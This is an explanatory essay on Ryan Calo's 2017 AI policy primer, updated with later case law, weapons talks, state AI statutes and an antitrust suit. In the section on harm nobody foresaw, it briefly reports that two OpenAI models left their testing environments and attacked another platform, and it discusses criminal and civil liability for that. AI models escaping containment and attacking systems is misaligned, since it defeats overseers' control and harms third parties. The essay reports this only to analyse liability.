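# Ryan Calo's "Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap" (2017)

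## What the essay is, who reads it, and why it says "policy"

Ryan Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (2017) is a 37-page essay in the UC Davis Law Review about the questions AI raises for government. Calo sorts these questions into five domains: justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and the displacement of labor. He adds four problems that cut across the domains, and he closes by rejecting the fear that AI threatens human survival. He wrote for newcomers, whether officials, investors, scholars or students, and he mostly describes problems without solving them.

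Calo is a law professor at the University of Washington, where he has taught since 2012 and co-founded two research centers, the Tech Policy Lab and the Center for an Informed Public. He studied philosophy and then law, and has no formal training in AI. By 2017, he had hosted the first White House workshop on AI policy and co-founded We Robot, a conference on robotics and law.

The essay began as a paper for a symposium marking the law review's fiftieth anniversary, *Future-Proofing Law: From rDNA to Robots*. On August 9, 2017, Calo posted a 30-page draft on SSRN, a site where scholars share papers ahead of publication, under the shorter title "Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Roadmap". The blog Boing Boing recommended the draft as a well-ordered list of questions but warned readers not to expect answers. The law review published the final version in December 2017, with "Primer" added to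 the title and the domain Calo had first called "privacy" changed to "privacy and power". The University of Bologna Law Review reprinted the essay in November 2018. Some teachers still assign the August draft instead of the published text.

### AI in 2017, and what counts as AI

Calo starts by pointing out that very little about AI was new in 2017. John McCarthy and others had coined the term at Dartmouth College in the 1950s. The *New York Times* had run the headline "A Robot Is After Your Job" in 1980, and Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had published a framework for dealing with biased computer systems in 1996. Even the neural networks behind the latest successes used decades-old techniques. By 2017, according to Calo, much faster computers and much more data had made those techniques work in practice, on tasks from diagnosing precancerous moles to driving cars, and policymakers had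 started to pay attention.

Policymakers had been slow to take up robots and AI. John F. Kennedy turned down calls in 1960 to hold a conference on robots and labor. Others later proposed a Federal Automation Commission, but it was never formed. Calo looked for congressional hearings on AI and found none before 2016, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee held one on advanced robotics and the Senate held the first devoted to AI alone. He credits the Senate hearing to the Joint Economic Committee, but his footnote pairs that committee's hearing on robots and automation with a press release about a hearing that Senator Ted Cruz chaired, so he seems to have treated two hearings as one. Also in 2016, the Obama White House held several workshops on AI and published three reports.

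AI has no generally accepted definition. Calo loosely defines it as a set of techniques for "approximating some aspect of human or animal cognition using machines". Early researchers hoped to build a general reasoning machine from symbolic systems, which arrange abstract symbols by logical rules. The results were disappointing, and research funding shrank in the late 1980s, a period known as the AI winter. Researchers then turned to methods that learn from real-world data, and to single tasks such as playing chess or converting speech to text. Machine learning is the most important family of these methods. Calo follows the law professor Harry Surden in defining it as a system's capacity to improve its performance at a task over time, where the task is often finding patterns in data. Deep learning is a type of machine learning that passes data through many layers to pick out useful features.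 Calo sets no minimum level of sophistication for AI, so a spam filter can count as well as driverless car software.

The definition of AI still works, since a large language model approximates some aspect of cognition just as a chess program does, but the account of AI as limited to single tasks is out of date. Ferraro and Jaffer (2026), in *The Emerging Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the syllabus of a seminar at George Mason University's law school, name large language models as part of AI's core technology, and one such model can translate, write code and answer legal questions. An ordinary chatbot now fits what Calo says researchers in 2017 called "artificial general intelligence", a system that can do tasks in more than one domain without necessarily mastering them all.

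### How a question gets onto the map

Calo says in a footnote that his criterion for including a question, if he has one, is "sustained attention by academics and policymakers". He looked for that attention in the White House reports, the Senate hearing, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, a national robotics roadmap, and the research wish list of the Partnership on AI, a body with members from industry and civil society. He also looked at workshops, including AI Now, We Robot and a series on fairness in machine learning.

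This rule is sensible for a primer, because a newcomer wants to know what people in the field are arguing about, and Calo can tell them. It is a weaker guide to what matters, because Calo was partly measuring the attention of his own circle. He had hosted one of the White House workshops, sat on the Stanford panel, advised AI Now and the fairness conference, and co-founded We Robot. He acknowledges this, calls his views idiosyncratic and invites criticism. But a reader who takes the list for a survey of the whole field will overestimate how independent its sources are.

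Selecting questions by the attention they receive also leaves out those that nobody has studied yet, however serious they later become. Ferraro and Jaffer give three of their thirteen classes to intellectual property, largely to disputes over copyright and the training of AI models. They also cover chatbots that harm children, sexual deepfakes, and AI's bearing on chemical and biological weapons. None of these topics has a heading in Calo's essay. It would be unfair to blame him for missing products that did not exist in 2017, but the omissions result from his selection rule as much as from the date. Somebody applying the same rule today would again choose questions that already have conferences about them.

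The essay gives a list, but Calo's later book, *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach*, sets out a procedure. The book came out in late 2025, according to the University of Washington (2026), and he means it as a guide to the legal analysis of technology. Wu's *Book review* (2026) gives the four steps as definition, envision, analysis and intervention, each with its own intellectual tasks for the scholar.

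### Why not "ethics" or "governance"?

Calo could have used "ethics" or "governance" instead of "policy". Both words appear in the name of a fund that the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had recently started. He allows that the choice of word may make no difference as long as the work is careful, but he takes about three pages to explain why he chose "policy".

Calo's first complaint about ethics is that people disagree about it: "both Kant and Bentham get to say 'should'". An official government policy, by contrast, settles what the rule is, even for people who dislike it. His second complaint is that even if everyone agreed on the ethics of AI, there would be no hard means of enforcement. A company that drops an ethical commitment pays no fine, so he expects the handful of companies that dominate the industry to prefer ethical standards to binding rules.

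Voluntary standards did multiply. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) use the term "soft law" for programs that set out substantive expectations but that government does not directly enforce. *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites a study by Gutierrez and Marchant that covered 634 such programs for AI. The number fits Calo's expectation but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show why the programs were created, and many of the people who drafted them came from outside industry. Calo returned to the subject in 2021 with a four-page paper, "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law", whose title suggests he still had doubts about soft law.

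He is not hostile to the people who write ethics codes, though. He sat on the law committee of one such project, run by the engineering association IEEE, and he describes the participants he met at the Partnership on AI as sincere. (His lab took money from Microsoft, which he discloses on the first page.) He advises looking at who drafts a set of principles, what they want, and how the principles are likely to affect markets and society.

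Calo has a different concern about "governance." The word covers so many arrangements that it is hard to tell who is governing what. In much academic writing, it also implies that authority will or should pass from the state to other actors. His example is the internet, where two nonprofit bodies, ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, work largely outside state control. Such an arrangement can protect a young technology from clumsy officials. But a few companies already control most AI development, and Calo thinks that using the word "governance" tacitly gives them responsibility for the rules as well.

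Calo uses "policy" in a sense that allows for new laws but doesn't require them. In 2017 he doubted that general AI statutes were wise or even feasible yet. He was confident, though, that governments should start planning, and that they could build expertise, investigate AI's effects on society, and make small fixes to existing law. He mentions one fix, proposed by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, that would stop companies from invoking trade secrets to keep criminal defendants from examining their software. Industry may try to influence policy, but in Calo's scheme it doesn't decide it.

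Calo's argument against relying on ethics is strong on enforcement, but his argument for policy has a gap. He credits policy with the finality of law and also with not needing any law, and a single measure cannot offer both. A statute with penalties binds a company because it is law, while a government study of automation binds it no more than an ethics code does. Even official decisions can be short-lived. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Ferraro and Jaffer assign, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Calo's view that public officials should answer questions about AI, with companies as one voice among several, is still reasonable and does not depend on policy being final.

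### When a safety promise breaks antitrust law

Calo points out that a professional code of ethics can itself be illegal. His main example is the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose canon of ethics forbade members to submit competitive bids, so clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. In the 1970s the Department of Justice sued the society under the Sherman Act, the main federal statute against agreements that restrain trade.

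In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Society defended its ban on competitive bidding on grounds of public safety. It argued that if engineers competed on price, some would do inferior work and endanger the public. It asked the Court to weigh this argument under the "rule of reason", the test by which judges decide whether a restraint on trade is unreasonable. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, refused, because judges applying the test consider a restraint's effect on competition and cannot accept the argument that competition itself is dangerous. Quinn (1980), an engineer, explained the ruling's limits to his colleagues in a legal note, *The United States Supreme Court Decision*. Engineers could still choose not to bid, but the Society could not stop those who wished to.

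Calo adds that the Federal Trade Commission challenged the same society's limits on advertising in the 1990s, and that regulators struck down codes written by structural engineers, doctors and chiropractors. He asks whether AI engineers will fare differently. On these precedents alone they might, because both of the Society's cases were about how engineers win customers. A code in which AI developers promise to test their products for racial bias does not resemble a ban on bidding, and Calo does not show that a court would treat it as one.

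In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had sued the companies behind those products in a California federal court in September 2026. The plaintiffs, who sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, allege that the companies agreed to slow down AI development, which would leave customers with less for their money. Most of the alleged coordination happened in public. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably the same day. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged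 that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

In 2017, Calo named seven institutions whose AI capabilities seemed to outstrip everyone else's. Google was the only one of the four defendants among them. In a footnote, he described OpenAI as a well-funded nonprofit trying to democratize AI.

This case differs from the engineers'. The Society had a written canon that applied to its members, so nobody needed to prove that an agreement existed. The subscribers must first convince a court that several executives publicly endorsing an idea amounts to an agreement. They object to a slower pace of development, whereas the Justice Department objected to a ban on price competition. So far they have only filed a complaint, which no court has tested.

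The companies will likely answer that they coordinated because racing was dangerous, which is close to the argument that Stevens rejected in 1978. The plaintiffs accordingly accept that any company may slow down by itself, and object only when rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Calo's warning was about codes of ethics, but the same law bears on any promise about safety that competitors make to one another. The promises most open to legal challenge are those that no company would dare to keep alone, and these may be the ones that matter most for safety.

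Calo's answer would be to bring in the government, and neither side of the lawsuit objects to that in principle. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations, although Altman saw no need to wait for one. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But the government was unwilling. President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, ruled out giving such powerful companies an exemption. Calo gives good reasons why private promises should not replace public rules, but his case for "policy" helps much less when officials will not write the rules and the law may forbid the promises.

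### In the classroom

Calo hoped that students would use the essay, and some do. Open Casebook's *Introduction to AI*, a chapter in a free online law casebook, lists it as one of four required readings, with the instruction to "skim Part II", the long inventory of questions that forms the roadmap. The newest reading on the list dates from October 2024, so whoever compiled it still thought the essay worth assigning about seven years after it appeared.

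In *Artificial Intelligence Law & Policy*, the syllabus for a seminar at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, Lin (2020) listed the August 2017 draft of the essay as optional background reading. Lin (2022) and Lin (2024) kept it as an option while the readings around it changed. By 2024 the required background included a 2023 experiment on whether citizens trust "trustworthy" AI in government. A 2021 primer from the Alan Turing Institute, written for the Council of Europe, was labelled "optional but recommended", while Calo's draft was only optional. In all three years, Lin required Anupam Chander's "Future-Proofing Law", a paper from the 2017 law review that shares its title with the symposium.

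Newer courses use other introductions. Ferraro and Jaffer do not assign the essay in their spring 2026 seminar. Their first class uses the *AI Policy Guide* of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason, which has one part on what AI is and another on the policy challenges it poses, much like the first two parts of Calo's essay. They then assign court opinions on copyright and chatbots, AI statutes from Colorado, Texas and California, and material on the European Union's AI Act. Almost none of this existed when Calo was writing, and a teacher in 2017 had to assign questions because there was so little law.

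The field has not settled on a standard text either. The syllabus of an AI law course at the University of Houston includes a notice that there is no textbook "as yet". At the University of Florida, *AI Foundations & Legal Practice* (Nguyen, 2025) starts with the technical principles of AI and moves on to governance. The web page for Princeton POLARIS Lab's undergraduate course *Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy* lists a different work by Calo, a later article on privacy law written with María Angel. A handful of syllabuses like these can establish that teachers have used the essay, and in what role, but not how it ranks among the many introductions to AI policy that now compete with it.

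## Decisions about people, the use of force, and safety

### A bad camera and a prison sentence

Calo starts with justice and equity, which he splits into two problems. One, which he calls "inequality in application", occurs when an AI product works worse for some groups, or when institutions use it only on some groups. A camera's software classified a Taiwanese-American blogger's open eyes as closed and displayed a warning that she had blinked. Google Translate translated Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". The cause is often the training data. For example, an image system trained mostly on white faces works best on white faces.

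Even with better data, police could still use prediction selectively. They use maps of predicted crime to decide where to patrol, which Calo says leads them to harass African Americans disproportionately, but they don't routinely use the same techniques to predict which officers will use excessive force.

The other problem Calo raises is "consequential decision-making", in which AI makes or helps to make decisions about a person's liberty, money or health. He treats it separately because such decisions, especially by government, come with procedural guarantees. Under the Constitution, for example, a state must give someone due process before imprisoning them, which is roughly notice of the case and a fair chance to answer it. When a judge consults a risk score at sentencing, part of the case comes from software, and the defendant needs some way to contest it.

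People disagree about how far defendants should be able to challenge their risk scores. Calo cites the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling on Eric Loomis, under which a defendant may review and challenge the score but not the algorithm. A defendant can therefore object that the score counts an arrest that never happened, but cannot argue that the formula gives arrests too much weight.

The same error can fall under either heading. Calo also mentions a man of Asian descent whose passport photo a computer rejected for "closed eyes". This is the same mistake the camera made, but here it obstructs a citizen's application for an official document. Calo distinguishes the two problems by setting rather than by kind of software, and he concedes that they overlap.

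### Which values can a machine take over?

Calo proposes to study consequential decisions in three steps. Policymakers would first list what existing procedures are meant to protect, which is difficult because these aims conflict. For example, the federal rules for civil lawsuits call for proceedings that are "just, speedy, and inexpensive."

They would then decide which of these values can be delegated to machines. Deep learning may find a correlation without being able to explain it, which makes it a poor basis for a search warrant or a judge's finding of fact. Mercy may not be possible to build into software. Calo's examples of mercy are a prosecutor's discretion not to charge, an executive pardon, and the rule that courts read criminal statutes narrowly. He thinks even a well-designed machine perhaps should not make some decisions, such as taking a patient off life support.

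They would design and vet a system only after that. Researchers agreed in 2017 that it should be fair, accountable and transparent, but Calo thought they had neglected efficiency, since even a perfect process leaves everyone else waiting if it handles only a few people a year. He also adds accuracy, because rolling a die to set a sentence would be transparent and free of racial bias, but nobody would call it fair.

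### Fair by one measure, unfair by another

Fairness contains values that conflict. For example, a tool might flag defendants as likely to reoffend in two groups of 1,000, where 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
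| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 120 |
| All people the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders. Yet it wrongly flags people who would have stayed out of trouble four times as often in group A. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these figures:

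wrongful-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

In this formula, p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders the tool catches. With v and c both at 0.6, the rate of wrongful flags is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 for group A and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.1 for group B. If p differs between the groups, then v, c, or the rate of wrongful flags must differ as well. A designer could cut group A's rate of wrongful flags to 10% and keep v at 0.6, but the tool would catch only 75 of that group's 500 reoffenders.

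In 2016, the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova showed that an equally reliable rating had to produce unequal errors because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years.

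Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for tools that give probabilities. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people who score 30% reoffend. Reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups. Non-reoffenders must also have the same average score in both groups. A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

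The two groups above show why. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of reoffenders in the group. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders, with both averages the same across groups. Then group A requires 500x + 500y = 500, and group B requires 800x + 200y = 200. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly who will reoffend. The proof doesn't depend on a computer producing the scores, so replacing the tool with a panel of human experts would not help.

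Calo cites this paper to support his claim that several researchers "have measured" how making a system less biased or more transparent can make it less accurate. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved theorems rather than measuring anything, and their main result is that fairness conditions conflict with one another, not with accuracy. He isn't entirely wrong, because a later part of the paper shows that when two groups reoffend at equal rates, meeting all three conditions can reduce accuracy. The main theorem does, however, undermine his conclusion, which offers policymakers a choice between systems that "somehow maximize for all values" and a tradeoff that society accepts as valid. For these three conditions, only the tradeoff is available outside the two special cases.

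The arithmetic also depends on the reoffending figures being accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues note that courts and researchers usually count arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol group A's neighborhoods more heavily, some of the gap between 500 and 200 comes from the patrols. Calo's two problems are then connected, because selective policing supplies the data for the sentencing score.

### Agencies that hand over their own judgment

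Calo went further in later work with the law professor Danielle Citron. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Citron and Calo (2019) describe government computers that cut off Medicaid for cancer patients, deny people food stamps and purge voters from the rolls. Hearings might correct such errors one person at a time, but Calo and Citron (2021), in a longer article with the same main title, argue that automation also undermines the case for giving agencies power. Legislatures delegate power to agencies because agencies are supposed to be expert and adaptable, and an agency gives up those qualities when it hands its decisions to software.

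They would let agencies adopt a tool only when it strengthens the grounds for trusting the agency. This test is better than asking whether a human remains involved, but it will be hard to apply to a tool that makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers but that no caseworker can explain.

Europe has the more developed binding law. In 2017 Calo wrote that Europeans had a right to human involvement in consequential decisions and that a right to an explanation was pending. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions that include explicit consent. In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score itself counts as a decision when the lender draws strongly on it, rejecting the argument that only the lender makes a decision. In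 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that people may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so the right Calo called pending now exists, at least for credit. Policing and criminal punishment fall under a separate directive.

### What is "meaningful human control"?

Calo treats the use of force as a special case of consequential decision-making. He writes that, by international consensus, people should never give up "meaningful human control" over a decision to kill. That overstates the agreement, and his own footnote quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who found no consensus on what the phrase requires. Calo lists some of the questions it leaves open, such as whether a person may simply monitor the weapon or must choose the target, and whether the rule covers defensive systems as well as offensive ones.

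Suppose software picks the targets and an officer has ten seconds to approve each one. A human formally makes every decision to kill, but whether that control is meaningful depends on what the officer can see, how much time they have to think, and what happens to them if they keep refusing.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like this officer's a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the officer takes the blame for a failure that other people designed or ordered. Calo describes the fear that soldiers will be placed in the loop solely to absorb liability. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a rule that requires a human but doesn't specify how much control they must have gives an army a reason to add one, whether or not that person can stop anything.

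Diplomats have been trying to write a standard in UN-backed talks in Geneva. In September 2025, they were debating the meaning of a newer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The phrase also appeared in the December draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025). Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the draft required such control without clearly banning weapons that lack it. The drafters had also deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using it.

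On September 4, 2026, the expert group adopted a report by consensus. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the definition a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. This excluded, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery does not need. The new wording requires only that the parts operate together, and Sari thinks it could cover any networked sensor capable of supplying data for a targeting decision. The group's chair said the meaning had not changed.

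The definition also leaves Calo's question about monitoring unanswered, because it doesn't specify whether ten seconds and an approve button count as "intervention". The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reported that the UN text no longer included phrases on human control. Human Rights Watch was more hopeful, and judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

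Those negotiations did not start. On November 21, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Calo had anticipated the difficulty, because he doubted that the American military would let its rivals have faster weapons, whatever controlled them.

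A treaty on human control would not settle who is responsible for a mistake. In an article ThePrint carried in March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, who chairs the talks, said some participants want new rules because the laws of war bind states and individuals, not machines. A treaty on weapons of war would also not cover police, border agents or private guards, whose use of force Calo raises in a footnote.

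### Safer than which humans?

Some members of Congress had argued that the country should embrace driverless cars once they drive more safely than people. Calo finds this standard inadequate because it doesn't specify the comparison. The human driver might be unassisted or might have the latest safety features, such as automatic braking. The car might be safer on average or in all conditions. A driverless car that crashes half as often as people do on dry roads but twice as often in snow could have an excellent national record and still be a poor choice for a Minnesota winter. Calo also asks how much safer the car must be before governments tolerate or subsidize it, which is not a question engineers can answer.

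Even after somebody has set a safety threshold, it is difficult to check whether a system meets it. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than they are. A major software update might mean starting the test again. This difficulty is why the other methods Calo lists matter, which are testing parts of the software separately, causing faults on purpose to see how the system copes, running it in simulation, and supervising it in use.

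Calo names three candidates to do the testing: government, independent third parties, and the companies themselves. American states have begun to choose among them for the most advanced AI models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes laws in California and New York that rely mainly on the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

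The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the state's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. But an audit needs a standard, and if a company writes its own safety framework, an auditor can confirm that the company followed it but not that it was strict enough. The states have made progress on Calo's question of who tests, but have largely let developers decide how safe their systems must be.

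### Licenses for machines

People must qualify before they perform surgery or give legal advice. Calo notes that society has waived this requirement for some machines, such as autopilots, after supervised use showed that they worked. He doubts that the same approach will suit a surgical robot meant to bring skills to a place where nobody has them, because nobody there can supervise it. Human advisers on law, health or finance also owe their clients duties of loyalty and care that depend on judgment, and passing an exam doesn't show that software giving such advice can meet those duties.

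Calo's question has become harder to answer since 2017. His examples were health apps and a "robot lawyer" for parking tickets, narrow products whose purpose a regulator could at least identify. A general chatbot will discuss tumors, divorces and pensions, and no single profession's license fits it.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

Courts also set safety policy by making people pay for harm. Calo warns that civil liability may not fit AI with "emergent" behavior, which is useful or harmful behavior that its designers did not plan. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of harm. If nobody could have, the victim may have no one to sue. Calo leaves it to courts or regulators to fix this and notes that insurers will also influence the outcome through the terms they offer.

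Calo returned to the problem in August 2026, after two OpenAI models left their testing environments and attacked another platform. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) summarizes his comments to a television station. Calo doubted that a criminal case would succeed, because the company or individual would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That test is stricter than the usual one for recklessness. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while someone who is nearly certain of the result acts knowingly, which is more serious. A prosecutor who had to prove only recklessness would have an easier case than Calo suggests,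 though still not an easy one.

His other remark bears more on civil suits. He said that proving someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". A developer can say it didn't foresee the first case of a model breaking out of a test, but that defense gets weaker with each public incident.

### Laws that keep outsiders out

Victims, defendants and researchers can't prove much about a system they can't examine. Calo lists three legal barriers that experts wanted policymakers to remove. One is trade secret law, which Rebecca Wexler has proposed limiting in criminal cases. Another is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which worried researchers who test websites in ways the owners forbid. The third is the anti-circumvention provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking digital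 locks on copyrighted works, including software.

The hacking law has become less of a threat. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may use a computer system do not "exceed authorized access" merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The copyright barrier has eased less. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research into bias and other flaws in generative AI from the digital-locks rule. Illinois's audits will give an auditor access to the largest developers, but they won't give defendants or uninvited researchers any right of access.

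## Privacy, jobs, and what government needs to know

### What a grocery list reveals

In his discussion of privacy and power, Calo describes AI that works "only too well", whereas most of the problems covered so far come from AI that makes mistakes. People freely share facts that seem harmless, such as where they ate lunch or what they bought at the grocery store. AI can find patterns in those facts that no human would notice, and so "derive the intimate from the available". Calo cites a news story about the retailer Target, which worked out from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant before her father knew.

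Suppose 10,000 customers tell a store that they are expecting a baby. The store trains a model on what they had been buying, then runs it on all its other customers. Because of what those 10,000 people disclosed, the store can now use a woman's ordinary purchases to estimate how likely she is to be pregnant, even if she has told nobody. American privacy law has relied heavily on "notice and choice", in which a company announces what it collects and people accept or go elsewhere. That protects people only if they can foresee what the data will reveal.

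One alternative is to give consumers their own AI, but Calo doubts that they would keep up with companies in an arms race. He cites Decide.com, which advised shoppers when to buy until eBay bought it in 2013 and shut down the site.

The other alternative is to replace notice and choice with rules. In 2017 Calo left open whether policymakers would step in, but in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Calo, 2024), he asked the Senate Commerce Committee for a national privacy law. It would limit the data companies collect and keep, and treat inferring a sensitive fact about someone the same way as collecting it. He also warned that companies would use what they know about each customer to charge the most that person would pay at that moment. He noted that Uber had once studied whether people accept higher fares when their phone battery is running out.

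The inference rule is a good answer to the Target problem, but it would be hard to enforce. A model can learn which shoppers respond to coupons for cribs without anyone labelling those shoppers pregnant, and the company could then deny having inferred anything. Calo also overstated the technology when he said that companies can diagnose postpartum depression from Twitter activity with 83% accuracy. The study he cites, by Munmun De Choudhury and two colleagues, predicted large changes in new mothers' mood and behavior but did not diagnose depression.

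### Two rules that let the police watch

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since the 1960s, courts have mostly decided whether police carried out a search by asking whether they intruded on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". If police didn't, they usually need no warrant. Calo identifies two rules that fit badly with AI. The first is that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public. In 1983 the Supreme Court let police use a radio beeper to follow a car, since anyone could have watched the car on the road. The second, called the third-party doctrine, is that people have no such expectation in information they give to someone else. The Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialed phone numbers in 1979.

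An officer can tail one car, but cameras with facial recognition could follow everyone, and software could infer from their movements who is ill or having an affair. Calo thought the rule about public places would not last long and that the third-party doctrine would come under growing strain. In 2012 the Supreme Court had held that attaching a GPS tracker to a car was a search, and five justices had voiced concern about long-term tracking.

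*Carpenter v. United States* was pending when Calo wrote. Investigators looking into a string of store robberies had obtained 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter's phone from his wireless carriers without a warrant. In June 2018 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that this was a search and that police generally need a warrant for such records. The majority called its decision narrow. According to the UNC School of Government's summary of the case, the majority left conventional tools such as security cameras alone and took no position on real-time tracking.

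The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to reveal which phones had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google recorded many users' positions about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. It gave police anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

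The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to give Google the data. Six justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, reasoned that even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, and that people don't give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways. The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the ruling, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant.

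Calo was right about the third-party doctrine. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not the reasoning, asked whether the majority meant to give the doctrine a "quiet burial". The privacy scholar Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, agrees that the ruling sharply curtails the doctrine, but how far is unclear. The lawyer William Fallon points out that Pennsylvania's highest court had ruled before *Chatrie* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

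The rule about public places has lasted better than Calo expected. Kagan distinguished the beeper case partly because police had followed the car only on public roads. A city that runs facial recognition on its street cameras can still argue that it sees only what any passerby could see.

Neither ruling fully resolves Calo's concern about inference. The justices protected location records because those records are revealing in themselves. A grocery receipt, however, reveals little until a model combines it with thousands of others, so a judge who looks at each receipt separately may find nothing worth protecting.

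### Buying what police would need a warrant to demand

The government can also buy data. The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data from private sellers (Techdirt, *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*, 2026). Solove answers "Maybe" when asked whether such purchases remain legal after *Chatrie*. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) urges Congress to make agencies disclose what they buy and how they use it. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) warns that the Pentagon could turn commercial language models into a surveillance tool against Americans. An agency that used a model to search purchased data could do what Calo feared without a judge's approval.

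Calo also considers software that searches everyone's data but alerts police only to crimes. Some scholars argue that this isn't a search, because no human sees anything lawful. Calo cites *Florida v. Jardines* for the idea that people have no privacy interest in contraband, but the Court held in that case that bringing a drug-sniffing dog to a front porch was a search. A better precedent is *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), in which the Court allowed a dog sniff during a traffic stop. *Chatrie* makes the argument harder to sustain for location data, because Kagan treated the police's acquisition of the records as the search, whatever the records contained.

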